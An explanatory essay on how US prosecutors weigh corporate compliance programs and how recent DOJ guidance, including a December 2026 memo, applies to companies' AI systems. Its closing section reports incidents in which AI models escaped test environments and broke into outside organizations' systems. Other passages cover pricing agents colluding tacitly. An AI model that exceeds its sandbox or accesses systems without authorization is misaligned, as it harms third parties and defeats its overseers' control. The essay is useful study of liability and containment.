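# Corporate Compliance Program Guidance as a De Facto Standard for AI Controls

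## What is a compliance program, and why do prosecutors judge it?

A corporate compliance program consists of the policies, people, training, monitoring and discipline a company uses to try to prevent and detect lawbreaking by those who act for it. A typical program has a code of conduct, compliance officers, a hotline for reporting suspicions and regular audits. In the United States, federal prosecutors judge the program when they investigate a company for a crime. Their opinion of it affects whether they charge the company, how much it pays and whether an outside monitor later checks that it has fixed its problems.

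Prosecutors publish the questions they ask about compliance programs, mainly in the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), or ECCP. The department's Criminal Division has revised the ECCP several times since 2017, and it has covered AI since September 2024. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced a separate memorandum for companies that "develop, deploy, or use" Super Intelligence (SI), now the US government's official term for AI of every kind. Neither document requires companies to do anything, but companies might pay attention anyway, partly because it takes little to make a company guilty of a crime.

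### How little it takes

A company can act only through people, so American courts hold it responsible for crimes those people commit. Lawyers call this doctrine *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, a chapter of the Justice Manual (the department's handbook for its own lawyers), sets out a two-part test. The person must have acted within the scope of their duties and must have intended, at least in part, to benefit the company. The doctrine covers directors, officers, employees and agents (people and firms that act on the company's behalf), regardless of rank.

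Neither part is hard to prove. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a company, Automated Medical Laboratories, for what an employee of one of its subsidiaries had done. The company argued that the man had acted for himself, to advance his career. The judges replied that his advancement depended on the company doing well and staying out of trouble with the Food and Drug Administration, so he had acted partly for the company. On that reasoning, almost anyone who breaks the law to look good at work satisfies the second part of the test. The company doesn't have to gain anything from the crime, because the court treated actual benefit only as evidence of what the employee intended. The doctrine doesn't cover conduct against the company's interests or purely for someone else's, such as stealing from the employer.

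A compliance program is no defense to any of this. In 1983 the same appeals court held that a company can be guilty of its employees' antitrust violations even if they broke company policy or express instructions. In 2006 another court added that honest efforts to enforce the rules do not automatically clear the company. A 1979 decision does allow company policies as evidence on whether the employee meant to benefit the company, but that use is narrow. A company that wants to argue that it tried hard to prevent the crime mostly has to do so outside of trial.

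In a company with fifty thousand employees, someone will almost certainly meet the two-part test at some point. Prosecutors cannot charge every such company, so they have to choose. The Department of Justice tells them that they have "substantial latitude" over when, whom, how and whether to prosecute, and it sets no presumption for or against charging a corporation. Because the law is so broad, most of the outcome depends on their discretion, and the quality of its compliance program is one of the main things a company can point to when it asks for leniency.

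### Where the program counts

The program matters first at the charging stage. Section 9-28.300 of the Justice Manual lists eleven factors that prosecutors should weigh, including the seriousness of the offense, how far the wrongdoing spread, the company's past record, its cooperation, and the harm that prosecution would do to innocent shareholders and employees. Two of the factors concern compliance. One is how adequate and effective the program was, and the other is what the company has done to put things right, which can include building or improving a program. Section 9-28.800 has prosecutors assess the program by the same criteria at the time of the offense and at the time of the charging decision. A company that had a poor program at the time of the offense can therefore still help itself by having a good one when prosecutors decide whether to charge.

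How much a compliance program helps a company is uncertain. In most cases no single factor is decisive, and a serious enough crime can outweigh all the others. At best, prosecutors may charge only the individuals if the program is truly effective. They want to rule out a "paper program", one that exists in documents but does little to change conduct. The manual advises prosecutors to consult agencies with the relevant expertise when a business is outside their normal experience. It gives examples such as the Environmental Protection Agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission and medical boards, but none of its examples specializes in AI.

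When sentencing a company that has pleaded guilty or lost at trial, the judge consults the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which are advisory. Chapter 8, which covers organizations, took effect on 1 November 1991 after several years of study, according to Jackson and Grilli's *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*. Under this chapter, an effective compliance program can reduce the fine and bears on the terms of probation. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2013) defines such a program as one in which the company exercises due diligence to prevent and detect crime and promotes a culture that encourages ethical conduct and respect for the law. The definition also matters outside sentencing because the Criminal Division cites it throughout the ECCP.

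Last, prosecutors consider the program when deciding whether to appoint a monitor, an outsider who checks that the company repairs its compliance program after a case. The Justice Manual has no presumption for or against monitors. Prosecutors weigh the likely benefit against the cost and the disruption to the business, and they must not use a monitor as punishment. The decision depends heavily on whether the company has tested its controls. Prosecutors should consider a monitor if the controls are untested, ineffective or short of resources when the case ends, but a monitor may be unnecessary if the company has fully implemented and tested them. A monitor follows a written plan and reports regularly to the department. The department can shorten the monitor's term if the company improves faster than expected, or extend it if more misconduct is found.

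### How a case can end

Lawyers call the way a corporate criminal case ends its "resolution," and there are five kinds. The examples for the first four involve a hypothetical maker of medical scanners whose regional sales manager bribes a hospital buyer.

- In a declination, prosecutors close the case without a charge. The scanner maker discovers the bribe, reports it promptly, helps the investigators, dismisses the manager and fixes the way it approves payments.
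- In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors promise in writing not to charge the company so long as it keeps certain conditions, and no charge goes to court. The scanner maker did everything above, except that it reported too late to count as having come forward voluntarily.
- In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge in court but put it on hold, and they drop it if the company keeps its promises for an agreed period. Several sales offices paid bribes, and the scanner maker pays a penalty and spends three years rebuilding its program.
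- In a guilty plea, the company admits the crime in court and carries a conviction. Top executives knew about the bribes and let them go on.
- At a trial, the company contests the charge. Automated Medical Laboratories did so, lost, and lost again on appeal.

Since March 2026, one corporate enforcement policy has applied across the whole Justice Department. According to lawyers at Baker Botts, a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and puts things right in good time will generally get a declination and pay no federal criminal fine, if there are no serious aggravating factors. Companies that narrowly miss these conditions may get a non-prosecution agreement, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Launches New Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that the department expects a company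 putting things right to find the root cause of the misconduct and run an effective compliance program that fits its risks.

The two kinds of agreement exist because a conviction can hurt people who had no part in the crime. Employees may lose their jobs, and the company may lose the right to bid for government contracts. The Department of Justice describes the agreements as a middle ground between letting a guilty company escape punishment and harming bystanders. The department publishes them except in unusual cases, and wants each one to explain the reasons for the outcome. Those reasons may include the state of the compliance program at the time of the crime and at the end of the case. Other companies can read these explanations to learn what prosecutors gave credit for and what they did not.

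### The questions themselves

The Fraud Section, one unit of the Department of Justice's Criminal Division, published the first version of the *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* on 8 February 2017. It had 11 topics and about 119 sample questions, according to Winston & Strawn's *DOJ's Criminal Fraud Section Provides Valuable Guidance* (2017). Its first questions were about what caused the misconduct and who missed the warning signs. In 2019 the whole division took over the guidance and reorganized the topics around three questions, according to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Announces Publication of Guidance on Evaluating Corporate Compliance Programs*. Mayer Brown (2020) judged the changes in the June 2020 revision not extensive, though they pushed companies toward more sophisticated programs. The next revision, in March 2023, followed a memorandum by then Deputy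 Attorney General Lisa Monaco on individual accountability, repeat offenders and monitors. The risk assessment part of the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2023) still did not mention AI. The fifth version, of 23 September 2024, added questions about AI and other new technologies to that part and to several other places.

Prosecutors ask three questions about a compliance program. Is it well designed? Does it have enough resources and power to function? Does it work in practice?

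To judge a program's design, prosecutors first look at the company's business and the risks the company has identified in it, then check whether the policies, training, hotline, and scrutiny of outside partners match those risks. For example, a firm that sells to foreign governments through local consultants should monitor those consultants for bribery. If its program focuses elsewhere, it is badly designed, even if it is extensively documented.

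The questions about resources and power are more awkward to answer. Prosecutors ask whether compliance staff can reach the board directly, whether anyone has turned down their requests for money and on what grounds, and whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because they objected. Under the 2024 text, prosecutors also compare the technology a company uses to find business with the technology it uses to find wrongdoing. Such questions are, presumably by design, hard to answer by drafting another policy.

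Whether a program works in practice is the hardest question to judge, because by the time prosecutors look at a program, it has usually failed at least once. The Department of Justice acknowledges this difficulty and says that one failure does not show that a program was ineffective. If the program caught the misconduct in time for the company to fix and report it, prosecutors should take this as a strong sign that the program was working. Otherwise, they look at how the company tested its controls, whether it had caught other misconduct before, and how honestly it traced the causes of this misconduct. Even so, a prosecutor who already knows which control failed may find it hard to judge fairly how sensible the design looked beforehand.

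The department has said since 2017 that its sample topics and questions "form neither a checklist nor a formula". Prosecutors adjust for a company's size, industry, locations and regulatory environment, and they may skip some questions and add others. This flexibility means that a firm of forty people doesn't need the compliance department of a global bank, but also that no company can find out in advance that it has done enough. There is no certification, and a firm with a good answer to every question may still be charged.

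### Rules, guidance and what firms treat as required

The ECCP is therefore guidance, a statement by officials of how they intend to use the powers they already have, rather than a binding rule. A binding rule, in a statute or a regulation, requires a company to do something, and a company that fails to do it breaks the law even if no harm follows. For example, the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations require banks to have controls against money laundering. For most companies, however, having no compliance program is not in itself a crime. When the Department of Justice put the charging principles into its manual in 2008, it described the manual as "binding on all federal prosecutors". The principles do not bind companies or give them any rights, so a company cannot go to court to complain that prosecutors undervalued its program.

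A de facto standard is a practice that firms treat as required although no law requires it. Guidance can become one if enough companies decide that ignoring it is too risky, and there are hints of this with the ECCP. The department wrote it for prosecutors, yet *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024) recommends that companies use it to assess how the department might judge them. ArentFox Schiff's *Recent Updates to the DOJ's Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* stresses that the ECCP is not a set of rigid standards, but still points readers to the hallmarks of a good program. However, law firms sell this kind of advice, so their interest is weak evidence of what companies actually build.

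The Department of Justice's December 2026 memo raises the issue for AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI, and the department is not creating a new legal regime. Yet when it announced the memo, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs its SI Task Force, called on companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". He was asking for limits on what an AI system may do, continuous monitoring and outside checks, which engineers would recognize as controls. The office making this request has leverage because it decides whether to prosecute. Can guidance of this kind shape how companies test, monitor and contain their AI systems, and can it do so more than regulation does?

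## What do prosecutors ask about a company's AI?

On 7 March 2024 Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, told a conference of white-collar lawyers in San Francisco that "fraud using AI is still fraud". On that view, prosecutors could rely on existing crimes but needed to know how to judge a company that used AI. According to Shearman's *A Stark Warning from the DOJ to Consider AI risks*, she told the Criminal Division the same day to add the risks of AI to the ECCP. A month earlier she had said that prosecutors would seek longer sentences for crimes that AI made significantly more dangerous.

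The division published its revision on 23 September 2024. In a speech carried in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*, Nicole Argentieri, then head of the division, announced additions in three main areas, starting with AI. Her example of the danger, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*, was "false approvals and documentation generated by AI". In such a scheme, a person uses AI to get past a company's checks, perhaps by forging a manager's email approving a payment. Her example did not include software that acts without a person operating it, which is central to the December 2026 memo.

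### The 2024 questions

Most of the AI questions are in one long paragraph on emerging risks, in the risk assessment part of the ECCP. A few others appear in the parts on policies, data and continuous improvement. The division kept the basic framework, and the Department of Justice's *Redline Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs March 2023 v. Sept. 2024* (2024) shows no change to the charging factors at the start of the document. The questions apply both to AI that a company uses in its business and to AI in the compliance program itself, as Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program* pointed out. Software that scans payments for signs of bribery is an example of AI in a compliance program. The ECCP takes its broad definition of AI from a White House budget office memo on federal agencies' own use of AI. Under that definition, no system is too simple to count as AI,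 but software that only follows rules written by people is excluded.

Prosecutors first ask whether the company has considered the risks of its AI. They ask whether it has a process for spotting emerging risks, how it assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, and whether it manages these risks together with its other business risks. An insurer that uses AI to settle claims would want to show that someone had considered how the software might produce false statements to a government health program, not only how often it crashes. It would also want to show that the people in charge of its other risks knew about that one.

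They also ask whether controls limit the technology to its intended purposes. Limiting use is harder with AI than with most software because a general-purpose model can do many things. An employee can use a chatbot the company bought for drafting letters to rank job applicants or check expense claims, without installing anything or asking anyone. To answer the prosecutors' question, a company must first have decided what its AI is for, and many companies have probably never written that down.

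On reliability, prosecutors look for controls that monitor whether AI is trustworthy and whether employees use it in line with the law and the company's code of conduct. They ask whether the company tests whether its AI works as intended, and how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values. The question about speed may be the most demanding in the 2024 text, since a company can't answer it well without having measured how long detection and correction take.

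Prosecutors ask how a company measures the "accuracy, precision, or recall" of its data analytics models. Suppose 50 of a company's 10,000 payments are improper, and its software flags 200 payments, including 40 of the improper ones.

- Precision is the share of flagged payments that really are improper: 40 out of 200, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of improper payments that the software flags: 40 out of 50, or 80%.
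- Accuracy is the share of all payments that the software sorts correctly: 9,830 out of 10,000, or 98.3%.

Software that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate, so a compliance officer who reports only accuracy tells the board almost nothing about how well the software works.

The hardest question to interpret is "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?", which the ECCP does not explain. The most natural reading is that a company should know how well people did a job before it judges how well AI does it. Suppose a bank's clerks wrongly cleared 6 out of every 100 suspicious transfers, and the software that replaced them wrongly clears 4. The software looks better, but if the clerks' mistakes were scattered and the software's all involve one type of transfer, a money launderer who finds the gap can use it every day. I suspect few companies measured their clerks'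 error rates before replacing them. The question could also be about how much human judgment remains in the process, so a careful company would prepare for both readings.

Prosecutors also ask how the company monitors and enforces accountability for the use of AI. To do this, a company would probably have to name people who are responsible for particular systems. Prosecutors ask how the company reduces the chance of deliberate or reckless misuse, including by insiders. The word "reckless" extends the question to people who may not intend to deceive anyone, such as a salesman who pastes AI-written test results into a government bid without checking them. They also ask, in general terms, how the company trains employees to use technologies such as AI.

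The ECCP compares the technology a company uses to find business with the technology it uses to find wrongdoing, and that comparison also applies to AI. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that Daniel Kahn, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, said the day after the update that prosecutors would want to understand any gap between what a company using AI gives the business and what it gives compliance. For example, a trading firm with AI on every desk would have to explain why its compliance team works from spreadsheets.

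None of these questions specifies a threshold, so a prosecutor could accept almost any error rate if the company had a good reason for tolerating it. The questions are better suited to companies whose AI helps employees make decisions than to developers or companies whose AI acts with little supervision. None of them deals directly with isolated test environments or ways to shut a system down.

### The December 2026 memo

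Attorney General Todd Blanche addressed his nine-page memo to the heads of all Justice Department components and to the U.S. attorneys, who run the federal prosecutors' offices around the country. The ECCP, by contrast, is a Criminal Division document. Robinson (2026) writes in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the memo supplements the ECCP and section 9-28.800 of the Justice Manual, so the 2024 questions still apply.

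Blanche issued the memo in coordination with the Super Intelligence Task Force, which the department had formed a month before. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the Task Force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI and is its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. According to Bonk (2026) in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, its stated aim is to ensure that the technology is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". The memo extends the Task Force's work to ordinary companies that might break the law through AI without meaning to, although the stated aim sounds limited to catching criminals who use AI.

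The name comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies, as far as the law allows, to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The definition covers much more ordinary technology than the name suggests. In a footnote, Blanche defines SI by reference to the technologies that an existing statute covered as artificial intelligence, together with their rapidly advancing capabilities. The statute describes a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A model that scores loan applications or forecasts a shop's coat sales fits that description. Robinson reads it as broad enough for many ordinary business tools. A company would be mistaken to ignore the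 memo because it has nothing resembling a superintelligence.

### From liability to delegation

The memo's first principle is that using AI "does not change the elements of an offense". Unexpected behavior by a system does not create criminal liability on its own, and a company cannot escape liability by handing a task to AI. Prosecutors still have to show that responsible people took part with the state of mind the offense requires. In a footnote, Blanche adds that the department also has civil tools and cites the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue those who knowingly submit false claims for public money. Under that statute, "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. A hospital group whose AI inflated its Medicare bills could therefore face a costly civil case even if prosecutors could not prove a crime.

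Under the second principle, prosecutors judge the quality of a company's controls separately from the question of guilt. Under most statutes, finding the controls deficient does not prove that anyone had a criminal state of mind. The Bank Secrecy Act is one exception. TD Bank's guilty plea in October 2024 included conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program. The separation also means that, as under the ECCP, one failure does not by itself make a program inadequate, and prosecutors may credit a program that gave AI suitable attention and resources.

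The third principle applies the Justice Manual's three questions, on design, resources and practice, to AI. It adds little by itself, but it means a company can't treat AI as a technical matter outside its compliance program.

The fourth principle, on delegation, goes well beyond the 2024 text. Prosecutors examine what the company permitted its AI to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were reasonable given the risks of the work. A system that suggests meeting times needs very little oversight, whereas one that can move money or sign contracts needs much more, even if both run on the same model.

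Blanche then warns that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not establish effectiveness by themselves. An instruction works only to the extent that the model interprets it correctly and acts on it. Legal rules are often unclear even to lawyers, and an instruction to obey them may conflict with another, such as an instruction to win a contract. A company that has written the instruction therefore doesn't yet know what the system does.

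A permission is more reliable than an instruction because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets anything. If a purchasing agent (an AI system that carries out a series of steps on its own) has no access to the payroll database, it cannot change salaries. But many crimes need no unusual access. A purchasing agent has to be able to email other firms, and it could use that access to exchange bids with a competitor. The company would need other controls as well, such as tests of how the agent behaves under pressure to cut costs, a person who reviews its messages, or an alert when it writes to a competitor. Prosecutors distrust compliance programs that exist only on paper for the same reason. They would not accept a code of conduct, which also instructs people to follow the law, as proof that people did.

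### Records, testing and incidents

Robinson gives the example of an AI agent that reprices a supplier contract overnight, emails the supplier and books the order without any employee acting. Under the fifth principle, prosecutors would ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what happened. That account has to cover what the system did, as well as the instructions people gave, the decisions they made and any warnings they received.

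Keeping these records is harder than keeping a copy of the contract because the instruction may be in one company's software, the model may run on another's servers, and the email and the order may each leave traces somewhere else. The memo's illustrative questions include whether independent personnel can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and third parties, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. A company with complete logs might pass the first test but fail the second if the logs are deleted automatically after thirty days and nobody knows how to stop the deletion.

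The memo's most specific example concerns zero data retention, under which the model provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that differ between providers. This keeps trade secrets and customers' personal data off the provider's servers, and privacy law may also give companies reason to choose it. But the provider then has no records to hand over later. Prosecutors ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. A company can therefore keep the arrangement and store its own record of what its agents did, though it may not need a detailed one for a tool that only corrects grammar. It is still unclear how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted data to comply with a privacy law.

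These questions have a precedent in those the ECCP added in 2023 about business messages on employees' own phones and on apps that delete messages automatically. It added them because investigators kept finding that the important conversations were gone. With AI agents, the missing evidence may include records of the conduct itself, as well as what people said about it.

The memo lets companies decide how to test their AI, which is looser than Stephen Weiss's call for independent checks in the announcement. A company breaks no rule if only its own engineers test its AI, but it will have less to show a skeptical prosecutor. Blanche also calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, informative.

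According to Smalley, firms should be ready to explain how managers learn of incidents and respond to them. They should also be ready to describe the tools they use to track and reduce risks. Prosecutors will consider how well the company's leaders seem to understand the dangers of AI. A chief executive who has approved two hundred agents but can't say what any of them is allowed to do would make a poor impression, even if the company's engineers had built good controls.

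### What the memo does not require

Blanche's disclaimers are as prominent as his questions. According to the cover page, the guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular technology, testing method, recordkeeping procedure or compliance structure. The department will apply existing legal obligations, as it would for any other product, rather than act as a general regulator. The Task Force may revise the guidance as the technology changes.

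Language like this is partly routine. In February 2025 Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, reinstated a ban on department guidance that imposes new requirements on the public, so a memo imposing them would have broken the department's own rules. The language also has a political reason. The Trump administration favors rapid adoption of AI and has resisted new regulation, and Smalley notes that this has drawn a backlash from the public and some Republican lawmakers. In the Department of Justice announcement, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward described the guidance as a way to encourage companies to adopt AI safely and to make the department's assessments more predictable.

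Because of the disclaimers, no one can prosecute a company merely for lacking agent logs, unless some other law requires them. A company that chooses a cheap manual review over an expensive monitoring product can defend its choice as reasonable, and a prosecutor cannot reply that the memo required the product. Small firms benefit most from this freedom, since a fixed list of controls would probably have been written with large firms in mind. But if a company has committed a crime through its AI, prosecutors can still count missing logs against its compliance program when they decide whether to charge, even though the memo was optional.

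The table sets out the main additions to the 2024 text.

| Subject | ECCP, September 2024 | Memo, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Criminal Division prosecutors | All component heads and U.S. attorneys |
| Delegated work | Intended purposes and a human baseline | What the company permitted, who oversaw it, and whether controls suited the risk |
| Instructions to AI | No specific question | "Follow the law" is not enough by itself |
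| Records | Business messages on phones and apps | A reliable account of what people and AI did |
| Zero data retention | No specific question | Whether it was reasonable, and what other evidence exists |
| Incidents | Speed of detecting and correcting bad AI decisions | How managers learn of incidents and respond |
| Guilt | Not a subject of the AI questions | AI does not change the elements of an offense |

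### Pricing algorithms

The department's Antitrust Division, which prosecutes price fixing, first published its own compliance guidance in July 2019, when it also began to consider compliance programs in its charging decisions. Before then, a company in a cartel could hope for leniency mainly by being the first to confess. The division added questions about AI in November 2024, two months after the Criminal Division did.

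Price fixing requires an agreement between competitors, and software can carry one out. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty to conspiring with other sellers to coordinate their prices through pricing algorithms. Those sellers had agreed among themselves. Cases are harder when rivals simply buy the same product. In August 2024 the Justice Department brought a civil suit against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords, and alleged that the software used private data from competing landlords.

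The division's questions are therefore more specific than the ECCP's. Prosecutors ask whether a company's risk assessment covers AI and "algorithmic revenue management software", the industry's term for programs that recommend prices. They also ask whether compliance staff take part in deploying these tools and understand them, and what the company does to reduce the risk. The division's civil lawyers consider many of the same factors, which matters because much of the litigation over shared pricing software has been civil.

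Blanche's memo also went to the Antitrust Division, so a landlord under criminal investigation over its pricing software could face both sets of questions. Prosecutors might ask whether anyone in compliance knew where the recommended rents came from, and whether the company can still show what the software recommended and who accepted it.

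## When can an AI system's conduct make a company criminally liable?

Prosecutors would ask the landlord those questions only because they already suspected a crime. If a company's AI does harm but nobody has committed an offense, prosecutors have no charging decision to make and so never evaluate the compliance program. The guidance's reach therefore depends on how often harm done by AI is also a crime. Often it isn't, because most serious federal offenses require a guilty state of mind, and the people in charge of the software may not have known what it was doing.

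### What someone has to know

Suppose an importer uses an AI agent to fill in its customs declarations, and the agent understates the value of a shipment of shoes, which lowers the duty. Whether this is a crime depends on what people at the importer, starting with the shipping manager, knew and intended.

- She acts with knowledge if she has seen that the values are wrong and lets the declarations go out.
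- She acts willfully if she also knows that sending them is against the law. Courts read this word differently from one statute to another, but that is its usual meaning in white-collar cases.
- She is willfully blind if she strongly suspects the values are wrong and makes sure not to find out, for instance by telling the auditors to stop sending her reports.
- She is reckless if she knows the agent often gets values wrong and doesn't bother to check.
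- She is negligent if the problem never occurred to her, though a careful manager would have thought of it.

Prosecutors of white-collar crime usually need to prove one of the first three. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court accepted willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge, but only where a person believed a fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An overworked manager who doesn't read her reports doesn't meet that test. The December 2026 memo doesn't loosen the test, since Robinson notes that willful blindness counts only for offenses that allow it.

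When an employee lies on a customs form, the law can attribute both the false statement and the employee's intent to the company. An AI agent can make the same false statement but has no intent to attribute, so prosecutors have to look for intent among the people who chose, instructed and supervised the agent, and there may be none.

Courts can sometimes combine what several employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England after the trial judge had let jurors add together the knowledge of different employees. At an importer using an AI agent, an engineer might know that the agent guesses at values while a clerk knows that nobody checks them. Other courts have been wary of this approach, especially when it is used to establish an intent that no single person had.

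### Can software be a company's agent?

In law, a company's agents are people and firms. Engineers also use the word for AI systems, but their usage does not carry the same legal consequences. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a remark that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, made to a Senate hearing about one of OpenAI's incidents. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would produce something like an indictment with a confession in it.

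Current law doesn't allow the replacement. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, took a similar view of Perplexity's AI shopping assistant. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" under the federal hacking statute (quoted in Techdirt). The ruling came early in a civil case and covered only that statute, so other courts could still reach a different view under other laws.

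Legal scholars have long argued that the instrument view leaves a gap. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed that the law treat AI systems as legal agents of their operators, so that a system's actions, and even what it "knows", would be attributed to the operator. Mihailis Diamantis goes further on corporate liability in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), proposing that a company answer for an algorithm as it does for a human employee if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. Without such a rule, he warns, companies can reduce their liability by replacing people with software.

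Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that current AI has no human-like intentions, so it is pointless to search for them. They would judge AI conduct by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people who design and use the AI responsible. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law.

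These scholars disagree mainly about where the mental state should come from. Diamantis's proposal works well for offenses defined mainly by the act, but for fraud someone would still have to decide what it means for an algorithm to intend to deceive. Ayres and Balkin avoid that problem, but if courts applied objective standards to fraud, companies could be convicted for what amounts to carelessness. Courts and legislatures accept carelessness far more readily as a basis for damages than for a conviction. None of these proposals is current law, and the December 2026 memo keeps the traditional rule that responsible people must have taken part.

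### The likely offenses

Fraud is the easiest case to picture. Wire fraud, the charge prosecutors use most flexibly, requires a scheme to get money or property by deception and an intent to defraud. If a person directs the scheme, it makes no difference that AI carried it out. According to Carrier Management (2024), the department's March 2024 warning was aimed at people and companies that "deliberately misuse" AI for crimes such as fraud, price fixing and market manipulation.

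A sales chatbot that offers a money-back guarantee nobody at the company authorized is a harder case. At first, nobody at the company intends to deceive customers. But if the sales director reads the complaints, notices that the false guarantee has raised sales and leaves the chatbot running, a jury could reasonably infer intent. Any crime would begin on the day she understood what was happening, so a prosecutor would want the company's records of warnings as much as its records of the chatbot's output.

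It is also a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the federal government, even when not under oath. An engineer who submits an AI-written safety report with invented test results has not committed this crime if she believed the report. But a developer that knowingly lies to a federal agency about a safety measure, such as by claiming to have run a test it never ran, can be guilty even if no law required the measure.

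Export controls restrict sales of items such as advanced chips to certain countries and buyers. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties without proving that anyone knew about the violation. If an AI sales agent ships chips to a banned buyer because it missed a variant spelling of the buyer's name, the company should expect a civil fine rather than criminal charges.

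Software may be able to raise prices without the agreement that price fixing requires. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level. They kept them there by responding to a price cut with further cuts, then gradually returning to the higher price. Sara Fish and colleagues found similar behavior in pricing agents built on language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Buyers in such a market would overpay, much as they would if they bought from a cartel. But unlike the poster sellers on Amazon, these sellers would have made no agreement, and a company may lawfully respond to its rivals' prices.

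### Banks, and companies that bill the government

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, by contrast, a bank commits a crime simply by willfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program. TD Bank, for example, pleaded guilty after the Department of Justice found that between January 2018 and April 2024 it had left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. Executives held the compliance budget roughly flat as the bank grew. TD paid the department about $1.8 billion and accepted a monitor for three years.

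State of mind still mattered, but prosecutors could look for it in decisions about the program. Some employees took bribes from one of the networks, but prosecutors did not need an employee who understood each illicit payment, because people at the bank knew what the monitoring software left out and did not fix it. Congress has not passed a similar law for AI. Under such a law, a company could be guilty before any system caused harm if its executives knew that its containment was too weak and refused to pay for better containment.

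Under the False Claims Act, recklessness is enough for a civil case against a company that sells to the government. If a manager knows her software is often wrong and doesn't check its output, her company could owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Whistleblowers can start these cases themselves and keep a share of any money recovered.

In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with insecure software and misrepresented the software's security. The company admitted no wrongdoing. The Justice Department maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. On the same theory, an AI developer that misdescribed its containment controls in a federal contract could owe money even if no AI system had escaped.

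### When AI agents left their test environments

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The aim was to get information needed for a task, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted that no malicious person appeared to have started the attack and that nobody had reportedly directed its steps. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI later attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model and described the models as resorting to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

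Anthropic then searched its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Meta and Google have made similar disclosures, according to Tucker.

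The obvious statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Hugging Face had not authorized any access, so that element is simple. It is harder to determine who accessed the computer, but the Perplexity ruling helps. The court held that the shopper, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's site. Yang (2026) explained in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that the court reached this conclusion because the assistant ran in the shopper's own browser and Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's. OpenAI was testing its own models and had no outside customer to whom it could attribute the access, so its argument on this element would be weaker than Perplexity's. Anthropic's case is more complicated because an outside partner had built the tests.

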